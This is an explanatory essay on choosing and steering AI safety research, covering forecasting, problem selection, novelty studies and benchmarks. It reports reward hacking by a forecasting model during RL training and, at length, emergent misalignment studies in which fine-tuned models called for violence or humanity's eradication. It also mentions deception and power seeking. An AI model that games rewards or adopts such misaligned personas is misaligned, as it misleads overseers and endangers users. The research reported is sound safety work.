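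All five models underestimated large changes. When a score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2 standard deviations. Any careful forecaster with limited information would do something similar, although Bansal and colleagues treat this as a systematic error. A forecaster who can't tell which ideas will do exceptionally well should predict modest gains for all of them. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with an *R*² of 0.49 would predict a rise of only about one standard deviation in this case, so the models' predictions were not especially cautious. The models lacked the information needed to identify the outliers, which account for most of the value in a heavy-tailed field.

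### Good experiments and new directions

Current models are good at improving results on a given problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same eight research problems and had a separate AI system write the code, so that only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half of the computing time. Most of the 540 solutions that models submitted tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the lack of novelty may reflect the tasks and the limited time more than a weakness specific to AI.

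Predicting the results was harder. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs. They compared the models' error with the error of a naive guess (the score will be the same as last time) and with the smallest error that random variation allows. The models have closed about half of the gap between the naive guess's error and that minimum, and if the trend continues, future models would close 90% of it by October 2030.

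None of this involves choosing the problem. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, came closer by asking six models to propose small follow-up experiments to seven recent papers and rank them. He then had other AI systems run all 415 experiments and judge their value. A model's first choice was the most valuable of its five experiments in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment it had written down first worked about as well. About two thirds of the experiments built on the paper and 5% opened a new direction. When models ranked a set of proposals without knowing who had written them, they placed experiments that were both new and non-obvious at the top less often than chance would. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, and AI systems made every judgement of value, so these figures may partly reflect what AI systems tend to rate highly. Still, a funder who used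 these models to screen proposals would risk filtering out the kind that shifts a field.

### Predicting which topics will meet

Forecasting topics is easier than forecasting results because it doesn't require knowing whether an idea works. The usual method, link prediction, starts with a network of concepts, such as "reinforcement learning" or "image segmentation", in which two concepts are linked if they have appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power* (Valente, 2022) describes a contest that used a network of 64,719 concepts from AI papers published between 1994 and 2017. Contestants had to predict which unlinked concepts would later appear together.

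A simple program might record a few features of each unlinked pair: how many links each concept has (*x*₁ and *x*₂), how many neighbours the two share (*x*₃), and how fast each has been gaining links (*x*₄ and *x*₅). It then combines them into a probability,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₅*x*₅))

The program fits the weights *a* and *b*₁ to *b*₅ to an old version of the network, adjusting them until pairs that later formed a link get high values of *p* and the rest get low ones. It can then apply the same weights to today's network. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) compares ten methods on a network of this kind and finds, to its authors' surprise, that the best ones used features chosen by hand rather than a neural network that learned everything from the raw data.

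Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, extended the approach to more than 21 million papers from across science. They added citation records so the system could also predict how much attention a new combination would attract. Its AUC was above 0.9 in most of their experiments. The AUC is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen pair with the predicted outcome higher than a randomly chosen pair without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

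Even a system with an AUC of 0.9 can produce mostly false positives when the event is rare. A network of 64,719 concepts has about 2.1 billion possible pairs, nearly all of which never form a link. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unlinked pairs forms a link in the next few years, and that the system flags 80% of those and 15% of the rest, which is roughly consistent with an AUC of 0.9. Only about 1 in 190 flagged pairs would then form a link. Researchers can get a much higher success rate by considering only the highest-scoring pairs, but these tend to be combinations that an expert in the area would already expect.

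The way link prediction works also favours familiar concepts. A concept with many links is more likely to share neighbours with any other concept, so it scores well with almost everything, which is preferential attachment again. The method can suggest that two known topics will be studied together, but it can't predict a new topic, because a concept that nobody has written about has no node in the network. For example, a network built from papers up to 2016 could not have included the transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models have since used.

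Even when a topic is predictable, the idea that succeeds within it may not be. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models with the papers researchers later published in four areas. The models often proposed the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approach. They matched the papers' stated ideas at only 18% of the level that human communities reach.

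### Papers recognised decades late

Early citation counts can miss papers that become influential much later. Under preferential attachment, where well-cited papers attract more citations, a paper that starts well should keep its lead, but some papers start slowly and catch up. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics attracted little attention for decades, then became one of the most cited papers in physics after researchers began to study quantum information. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan named such papers "sleeping beauties".

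*Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) measures how strongly a paper fits this description. Draw a straight line from the number of citations in the paper's first year to the number in its best year. If *c*ₜ is the actual number in year *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line, the paper's "beauty coefficient" is the sum, over all years up to the best one, of

(*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

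A paper whose citations rise by one each year stays on the line and scores 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then ten in the next year scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. The measure needs no arbitrary minimum delay, and it shows that delayed recognition is a matter of degree.

Current models of citation growth cannot predict that a paper will gain many citations after years of neglect, because they all imply that a paper either gains citations early or never gains many. A funder who dropped every project with few early citations would therefore sometimes drop an important one. But most neglected papers stay neglected. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that, among papers with very few early citations, the chance of later gaining many falls rapidly as the period of neglect gets longer, so a lack of early interest is weak evidence against an idea.

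### The 2022 forecast about reinforcement learning

In May 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside thought that reinforcement learning resembled computer vision and language processing just before their upheavals. It needed careful tuning of many settings to produce reasonable results. Researchers often assumed that the current state of a task contained everything relevant about the past, while other areas had replaced similar assumptions with methods that handle long histories. Large models had also not yet transformed the field. Because an upheaval might mean that safety methods designed for reinforcement learning were "washed away", Hendrycks and Woodside favored safety work on deep learning.

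The upheaval did come. Developers now commonly start with a language model trained on a vast amount of text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. For ChatGPT, the rewards reflected people's preferences. Since 2024, companies have also rewarded models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

Mule and colleagues used this second approach on a small scale to train some versions of their forecasting model. For each pair of ideas, the model writes four answers, each with its reasoning. An answer earns 3 points for choosing the right idea or loses 3 for choosing the wrong one, and it gains or loses up to 1 point for its format. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average of the four more likely.

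The same experiment shows why the forecast about safety was less accurate. Partway through training, one version stopped writing out its reasoning, since it could earn the points for format and for the right answer without it. The team added a penalty for answers shorter than 600 characters, and the model began repeating three or four sentences. Another version learned to say that one idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. This is the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had warned about in 2016, when reinforcement learning was mostly used on games and simulated robots. Mule and colleagues got coherent reasoning from one version by first training it on a few good examples.

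The field changed as predicted, but its safety problems largely remained, and so did the method of learning from human preferences. Some techniques probably lost their value, such as those for keeping a simulated robot away from obstacles while it explores. The advice to prefer deep learning to reinforcement learning became harder to apply, because researchers who study advanced language models now need to understand both.

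The forecast also deserves somewhat less credit than its success suggests. It gave no date or probability, so it could hardly have failed by now. OpenAI had published its work on training GPT-3 with human feedback two months earlier, so the change had arguably begun. The post also did not specify what would replace the old methods. The replacement combined two well-known topics. Link prediction can catch this kind of development, but a high score for the pair would not have shown how important it would become.

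### Experts' forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts with dates and numbers are easier to check. In 2021, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI results for June 2022. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50.3%. They also expected 70.4% accuracy on a test of image classifiers under attack, and the result was 66.6%. The forecasters greatly underestimated progress in a general ability and slightly overestimated progress in robustness. Two benchmarks cannot establish a pattern, but these errors are more dangerous for safety planning than the reverse would be.

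The Forecasting Research Institute has since found similar errors over longer periods. In its 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

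Extending the current trend may not correct for this, because trends can change. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the efficiency with which the best models used computing time doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Someone who had extended the old trend for nine months would have expected an improvement of about 1.6 times, while the new trend gives 8 times. These estimates are rough, since there are only eight tasks. The quality of the same models' final results on these tasks showed no such break and doubled about every 15 months throughout, so a forecast that extended that trend would have been roughly right.

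These forecasts are also about what AI systems can do, and a field does not necessarily change when its systems improve, as the two years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT showed. To predict when a field will shift, a forecaster has to anticipate both the technical advance and the response to it.

### What a planner needs to know

Many decisions depend only on how likely a shift is. Suppose a safety team can build either a tool for the current method or a dataset that would work with any method. To use invented figures, the tool is worth 10 if the method lasts five more years and nothing if it doesn't, while the dataset is worth 6 either way. If *q* is the probability of a shift within five years, the tool is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) on average, so the dataset is the better choice whenever *q* is above 40%. The team doesn't need to know when in those five years the shift will come or what will replace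 the method. Anyone who thought in 2022 that reinforcement learning would probably go through an upheaval could have made this choice correctly.

Timing matters more for work that must be ready by a particular moment, such as training evaluators or testing a safeguard before a company needs it, but a range of dates is usually enough to plan that work. If a programme takes two years and the shift might come in one to six years, waiting for a better forecast mainly increases the chance of being late. The record of expert forecasts is a reason to take the early end of the range seriously.

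Only researchers who back a particular method need to predict which idea will succeed, and predictions of this kind have the worst record. Language models can already help decide which of several similar experiments to run first, and reviewers can weed out some weak work. Neither has shown much ability to recognise the rare idea that changes a field. Researchers who have to choose a method would do better to try several on a small scale and decide in advance what result would make them drop each one.

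## How researchers choose problems that can open a new area

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea will change a field, but researchers still have to decide what to work on. Hendrycks and Woodside propose a heuristic they call the edge of chaos, which is to choose problems that are neither too confused to work on nor already well ordered. They argue that bringing order to part of a confused area can have very high returns.

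### The edge of chaos

The name comes from the study of complex systems. In the late 1980s, Norman Packard and Christopher Langton experimented with cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly update by simple rules about their neighbours. Some rules soon freeze the grid, and others turn it into something like static. Packard and Langton suspected that the most useful computation happens under rules in between. The evidence is weak even for cellular automata, since Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield could not reproduce Packard's main result in 1993. The phrase is only an analogy when applied to research fields. Langton could calculate a number that roughly located a rule between order and chaos, but nobody has such a number for an area of research.

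A researcher using the heuristic first rules out areas that are too chaotic or too ordered. Hendrycks and Woodside classify much of the work on "futuristic" risks as chaotic, because nobody knows which systems those risks will come from. In a fully ordered area, other people have already done the easy work. Hendrycks and Woodside's main example of a project between these extremes is designing a metric for a problem that has none.

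The researcher then considers five questions about the area:

- Have there been substantial developments in the past year?
- Has the way people think about the problem changed recently?
- Is it unclear which changes of method will succeed?
- Is there a new and coherent approach that few people have explored?
- Has anyone come close to making something work without quite succeeding?

More "yes" answers make the area more promising, although Hendrycks and Woodside give no weights or passing score. They add that an area that has been deeply confused for a long time is more likely to be chaotic than a new approach is. The questions are better for judging whether an area is changing than whether it is valuable. In early 2023, for example, nearly any topic connected with ChatGPT would have received many "yes" answers.

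The rule for the project itself is to do only one or two non-standard things. A project must depart somewhat from existing practice to be original, but other researchers may not understand it if it departs too far. Each unusual choice also adds a chance of failure. If each has an independent 50% chance of working and the project needs all of them to work, a project with one such choice succeeds half the time, while a project with five succeeds about 3% of the time. When a project with five unusual choices fails, it is also hard to tell which one was wrong.

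The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, fits the rule well. A transformer compares every item in a sequence with every other. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a transformer that treated each pixel as an item would make about 2.5 billion comparisons. The Google team cut the image into 196 square patches and treated each patch as an item, which reduced the comparisons to about 38,000. They left the rest of the design almost unchanged, so people who already used transformers for language could understand the result at once.

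Finally, the researcher keeps a list of ideas that do not work now but might after a change in the field or in AI capabilities, and checks it from time to time. Convolutional networks would have belonged on such a list before large datasets and fast graphics processors made AlexNet possible.

### Hamming's important problems

The mathematician Richard Hamming told scientists in *You and Your Research*, a 1986 talk based largely on what he had seen at Bell Labs, that they were unlikely to do important work unless they worked on an important problem. He complained that the average scientist plays safe. He considered a problem important if solving it would have large consequences and there was a reasonable attack, some way of starting that might succeed. Time travel would change the world, but it isn't an important problem in this sense because no one has a reasonable attack on it.

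Hamming estimated that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way to attack one of them. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend a similar list, but theirs is of ideas to revisit when conditions improve, rather than problems that still need a method. Hamming is also stricter about importance, which the five questions hardly address. A safety researcher who used only those questions could spend years in an active area with no bearing on any serious risk.

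His evidence is mostly his memory of successful colleagues. He is less likely to remember scientists who chose an important problem, had a reasonable attack and still failed. His test is also hard to apply in a young field, where people may not yet agree on what a reasonable attack would look like. One way around this is to try something that should be easy for anyone who understood the subject. Even if the attempt fails, it shows where understanding is missing.

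*A Quest for Knowledge*, an economic model of research, describes a similar trade-off. In the model, people guess the answer to an open question from the answers to nearby ones, and their guesses get worse with distance. If two known answers are close together, a new answer between them adds little, because people could already guess it. If the two are very far apart, a new answer between them still leaves wide gaps on both sides, and researchers have little existing knowledge to guide their search. The largest benefit comes from filling a gap that is wide, but not too wide. Like the edge of chaos, this idea is hard to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between real questions.

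### Steinhardt's method for ordering uncertain steps

After choosing a problem, a researcher has to decide what to try first. Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, which he wrote in 2018 as a graduate student, deals with projects in which several uncertain steps must all succeed. Many people start with the easiest step. Steinhardt used to do this too, and often found an obstacle in the hard part that made all the easy work useless. He recommends starting with the step that gives the most information per hour.

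In one of his examples, a project needs a long calculation of a familiar kind, which takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and an unfamiliar step, which takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Suppose that the researcher learns whether a step has worked only at the end of it, and abandons the project as soon as one fails. The expected time until success or abandonment is

calculation first: 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 hours

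unfamiliar step first: 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours

In either order, the chance that both steps succeed is 58.5% and a successful project takes 14 hours. The four hours saved come entirely from projects that fail, because the researcher finds out sooner.

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let step *i* take time *T*ᵢ and succeed with probability *p*ᵢ. Doing step 1 before step 2 is quicker on average if

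*T*₁ + *p*₁*T*₂ < *T*₂ + *p*₂*T*₁

which rearranges to

*T*₁/(1 − *p*₁) < *T*₂/(1 − *p*₂)

The researcher should therefore divide each step's time by its chance of failure and work from the lowest result to the highest. The calculation scores 12/0.1 = 120, and the unfamiliar step scores 2/0.35, or about 5.7. *Optimal Bureaucracy*, a blog post that applies the rule to automated checks on software, points out that it works for any number of steps, because swapping any two adjacent steps that are out of order always saves time. If the project also has a 3-hour step with a 70% chance of success, it scores 10 and goes in the middle. The best order then takes 9.4 hours on average, compared with 16 for the reverse.

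In practice, people often notice that a step is failing before they finish it. Steinhardt's second method assumes that failure is equally likely to show itself in every minute of work on a step. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* writes out the resulting failure rate:

*λ* = ln(1/*p*)/*T*

Its author no longer endorses the post as career advice, for reasons that do not affect the formula. The researcher now starts with the step that has the highest *λ*. A step takes (1 − *p*)/*λ* on average, because the researcher stops as soon as it fails. Steinhardt applies both methods to a 30-minute step with a 90% chance of success and a 4-hour step with a 40% chance.

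| Order | Expected time if failure shows only at the end | Expected time if failure can show at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30-minute step first | 246 minutes | 170 minutes |
| 4-hour step first | 252 minutes | 169 minutes |

The two methods use opposite orders, but the order changes the total time by a few minutes at most. Noticing failure early saves more than an hour in either order.

This is why Steinhardt thinks that sorting the steps is only a start. He advises researchers to run a quick test of every step before they complete any of them. Someone who wants to train a model on a huge dataset can first download a few thousand examples and look at them. Someone building a system with one difficult component can temporarily replace it with a substitute that has an unfair advantage, such as access to the right answers. If the system still performs badly, building the real component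 would not fix it.

The probabilities in these examples are invented, and Steinhardt admits that nobody can estimate real ones so well. The simple rule also assumes that the steps are independent and can be done in any order. As evidence for the approach, he reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project about every four months, though other changes contributed. This is one person's experience, but the advice to look for fatal problems early hardly depends on it.

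Steinhardt also warns that one failed experiment is weak evidence against a general approach, since the experiment may have tested a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out. He tries to work out why something failed so that he can rule out everything that would fail for the same reason. Noting in the list of ideas to retry why each one failed would also help, because the list's owner would then know which change in the field would justify another attempt.

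### What studies of novelty and team size have found

Several large studies have examined whether unusual choices pay. Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked at which journals appear together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals, they calculated

*z* = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

The expected count and standard deviation came from randomised versions of the citation network. A high *z* means authors cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, and a negative *z* means they do so less often. A paper counted as conventional if its median pair had a high *z*, and as novel if its most unusual pairs had a negative *z*.

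About 9% of the papers that were both conventional and novel were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with only about 2% of papers that were neither and 5% to 6% of papers that were only one. The pattern fits the advice to make one or two non-standard choices in an otherwise standard project. But the study measures the journals a paper cites, which is an indirect sign of what its authors did differently. It also can't show that adding an unusual reference would make a paper more successful.

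Published papers also don't show the main drawback of novelty, which is that a risky project may never produce a paper. Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2015) tried to account for this in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. They built a network of the chemicals that biomedical papers mention together and sorted papers by whether they repeated a known link, added a new link or introduced a new chemical. The riskier choices were rare. Innovative papers were more likely to have high impact, but Foster and colleagues concluded that the additional reward did not make up for the risk of failing to publish. The researchers had to infer that risk because failed projects don't appear in a database of papers.

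If Foster and colleagues are right, a scientist who mostly plays safe is responding sensibly to the rewards on offer, even if the field would gain from more risk. They think scientists take risks in the hope of extraordinary impact, and winners of scientific prizes had taken more of them. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific laboratories allocate their resources, suggests that some exploration helps laboratories even by ordinary measures. In its simulations, laboratories that never explored would have produced substantially less work and received far fewer citations.

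Team size may matter too. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and Evans measured how far a paper displaces the work it builds on. Suppose that *n*ᵢ later papers cite it but none of its references, *n*ⱼ cite both, and *n*ₖ cite only its references. Its disruption score is

*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references, *D* is 0.4. Across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, *D* fell steeply as team size increased.

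Later work has made this finding much less secure. Alexander Petersen and colleagues showed that *D* falls as reference lists grow longer. A paper that cites more earlier work gives later authors more chances to cite that work too, which lowers the score even if the paper is just as original. After adjusting for this and other factors, they found that the link between team size and disruption was very small and became positive for teams of eight or more. Researchers therefore have little reason to keep a team small in order to open a new area, though small teams have other advantages, such as needing fewer people to agree on a strange idea.

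### Emergent misalignment as a case

In February 2025, Jan Betley and seven colleagues reported a result that many other researchers soon took up. They fine-tuned language models, training finished models further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired an ordinary programming request with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what the models would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended violence as a way to make money quickly or called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

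A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, cite the original team's figures of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause misalignment.

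Betley's team discovered the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), so the edge-of-chaos questions did not lead them to this experiment. Experts surveyed before publication found the effect highly unexpected. The team's contribution was to recognise that the anomaly mattered and turn it into a clean experiment with controls.

Once the result was out, however, the area would have passed nearly all the questions. The experiment used standard methods, and only its training data was unusual. The team released its data and fine-tuning code, and anyone could ask a model the same eight questions. The work also needed little computing power. Edward Turner and colleagues soon produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), much smaller than the models in the original experiment. Drake and Eberstadt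 needed only one graphics processor for the versions that used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When they repeated the original training procedure on the Qwen coding model, 6.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, close to the original 4.7%.

Four months after the first paper, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment in every case. Good advice in the same areas did not cause it. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for inaccurate answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, which suggests that training drew on something the model had already learned.

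Their candidate was a "toxic persona". Using sparse autoencoders, they identified ten internal features that strongly control misalignment, one of which was linked to toxic characters. Amplifying that feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Amplifying single features raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%.

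Li and colleagues dispute the idea that a fine-tuned model adopts an evil character. They found that the model misbehaves most on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and how evil the answers are). That figure overstates how well they can predict a single answer, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of the network that worked best. A stronger objection is that a model trained on bad medical advice got worse when they removed from it the internal "misalignment direction" of a model trained on insecure code.

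The size of the effect depends heavily on details that seem unimportant. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training examples but changed advice into code or code into advice, the effect shrank by 52.5% on average. Drake and Eberstadt trained a general-purpose Qwen model on insecure code and got 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA, but 0.3% when they trained the whole model. A version of the effect also appears without training, when the prompt contains bad advice. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that eight examples of bad financial advice made 32.4% of the scored answers misaligned when presented as demonstrations, but only 0.7% when the same advice was presented as documents.

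Repairing a misaligned model may also be less simple than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to suppress the effect of insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially saw a model recover even faster, after 40 examples of good financial advice. The model then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent recovery disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths. They studied mainly one model and one kind of advice, so their result is more a reason for caution about such experiments than a refutation of OpenAI's.

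*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison so far, covering eight open models and 13 training datasets. It used 3,202 test items, while most earlier studies had used about 50 or fewer. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, which confirms that the bad answers cause the effect. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong. For example, one might deceive people while another gave dangerous advice. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still open, because supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models, data and training methods.

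It is also unclear how often the effect would arise in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found that natural human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reward hacking led to broad misalignment during the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use to build products. A developer could much more realistically cause the effect by accident this way than by training a model on thousands of flawed programs.

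### Do tractable problems crowd out the hardest ones?

One reasonable objection is that all this advice favours problems with quick results. By steering newcomers away from confused areas, it could leave even fewer people working on the problem that Soares considers central. Research on emergent misalignment gives this objection some support. Domingues and colleagues observe that many studies have each added a new way to cause the effect while reusing the original way of measuring it. Finding another dataset that causes misalignment is a fairly safe way to get a publication, even when it does little to explain the cause.

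Steinhardt's method shows when avoiding a hard problem is a mistake. In an invented example, an easy problem is worth 3, takes three months and has an 80% chance of success, so it yields an average of 0.8 per month. A hard problem is worth 100 but takes a year and has a 5% chance of success, so it yields about 0.4 per month and looks like the worse choice. But if a test in the first month would expose four out of five doomed attempts at the hard problem, the average attempt would last only about 3.6 months and yield about 1.4 per month, making the hard problem the better choice.

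Soares would answer that his problem has no such test, because current models will give little warning of the sharp left turn. If he is right, researchers who follow the advice to look for early information will rank his problem last, however important it is.

Hendrycks and Woodside reply that people are poor judges of which problems matter until they start working with real systems. They argue that researchers often discover the crucial variables in complex systems by accident, and that such accidents can happen only through empirical work. Emergent misalignment, for example, was a way for training to go wrong that experts had not expected, and it appeared in a system that anyone could examine. It also relates closely to Soares's interest in whether training gives a model the aims its designers intended. But it does not show what would happen to a well-behaved model whose abilities suddenly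 increased.

Fast feedback can therefore correct researchers' mistakes about the problems they study, but it is much less likely to reveal that they have neglected a problem that gives no feedback yet. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that imagining an all-powerful superintelligence can be a useful exercise, and object only to basing every research agenda on it. Soares also wants many different agendas, so in practice they disagree largely about how many people should work on problems where nobody can yet tell whether they are making progress.

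## Steering a field with problem statements, benchmarks and prizes

Describing a danger is rarely enough to get strangers to work on it. Machine learning researchers are more likely to take up a problem if someone has stated it precisely, chosen a task to represent it, written a rule for scoring the task, and reported a simple method's score as a baseline. The task and its scoring rule together make up a benchmark. Anyone can then try to beat the baseline, and people compete once the scores are public. A benchmark can bring hundreds of people to a problem without anyone hiring them, but if it is badly designed, they can spend years on something that doesn't matter.

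### How speech recognition became a contest

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this way of working to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. For decades DARPA had given leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions, and it had no reliable way to tell which projects were succeeding. Speech recognition looked especially risky to fund. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, had compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

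In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Each team would build a program to transcribe recordings it had never heard, and DARPA would count the words the program got right. The winner would get the grant, but every team would have to share its methods.

The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's program followed hand-written rules, while BBN Technologies used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that theory-minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when DARPA invited five more teams. These results settled a dispute that years of argument had not, even though counting correct words is a crude measure that ignores meaning and gives trivial words the same weight as important ones.

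Koch and Peterson conclude that benchmarks gave AI researchers a clear job, let newcomers contribute quickly and showed funders what their money had bought. Contests spread to computer vision and other areas, and a record score became almost a requirement for publishing at the main machine learning conferences. In exchange, researchers gave up some control over their field, because DARPA chose the problems and how to divide them into tasks. DARPA also paid the winners at a time when money for AI was scarce, so its success doesn't show that a public score alone would have been enough.

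### What the safety agendas attracted

Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that the first step on a new machine learning problem is to define a good metric, which is also their main example of work at the edge of chaos. They recommend studying a "microcosm", a smaller problem that resembles the real one closely enough to teach something about it, much as someone designing a racing bicycle might start with a wind tunnel. They warn that some microcosms leave out too much, including some gridworlds, in which a simulated agent moves around a board of squares.

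*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues published in 2016, was an early attempt to describe safety concerns in a form that machine learning researchers could work on. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which illustrates five problems:

- The robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish (side effects).
- It should not earn its reward by covering up a mess (reward hacking).
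- It should behave well even when people can check only a little of its work (scalable oversight).
- It should not learn about electrical outlets by putting a wet mop in one (safe exploration).
- It should cope with a building unlike the one it trained in (distributional shift).

These problems have received very different amounts of attention. Reward hacking is now a standard topic with several public benchmarks. Scalable oversight became a priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but attracted much less interest elsewhere. Researchers built small test environments for side effects and safe exploration, then mostly moved on to language models. A 2026 study by an Anthropic team covered ten widely studied alignment failures, including reward hacking but not side effects or safe exploration.

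*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* followed in 2021. The next year, Hendrycks and Woodside rated how neglected some of its problems were. Many people already worked on robustness to attacks, but only a handful worked on making models averse to gaining power or on moral decision-making. Honesty was a new area, and nobody was working on systems that do moral philosophy. Hendrycks and Woodside expected honesty to become less neglected soon, because the idea that a model's output should match what it holds true was easy to explain to other researchers. They were right, as deception was among the ten failures that the Anthropic team considered widely studied in 2026. Power seeking was also among the ten.

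The agendas probably deserve some credit, but language models also made several of these problems much easier to see. A model that flatters its users or lies under pressure gives researchers something to measure, whether or not they have read an agenda. It is also hard to tell how much benchmarks draw people to a problem, because the problems that are easiest to work on are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

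### Prizes and contests

Unlike a call for proposals, which funds work in advance, a prize pays for results. It can therefore reach people the organiser has never heard of, but it favours those who can afford to work unpaid.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas on its central problem, getting a model to report truthfully what another model believes. It received 197 proposals in about two months and gave prizes to 32, but the problem remains unsolved. The contest had no automatic scoring, so the centre's few researchers had to judge each proposal themselves, and entrants could not easily build on each other's results.

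The Inverse Scaling Prize opened later that year to collect tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and its organisers gave prizes to eleven. Google researchers then tested larger models on these tasks and found that performance kept getting worse on only four. The contest also gave other researchers a set of tests they could apply to new models.

These figures do not measure whether the contests drew lasting effort, since someone who enters once and leaves counts as much as someone who stays for a decade. To find out, an organiser would have to compare the entrants' later work with that of similar people who did not enter. DARPA's experience gives some reason to prefer repeated contests to a single prize, because its winners received money to continue and its teams could return the next year to try to beat a known score.

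### METR's time horizon

METR, one of the groups now working inside AI companies, created the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. The measure, called the time horizon, rates a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and usually takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes people a time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

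*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, so *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is therefore one hour. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model works for four hours or can replace an employee for half a day.

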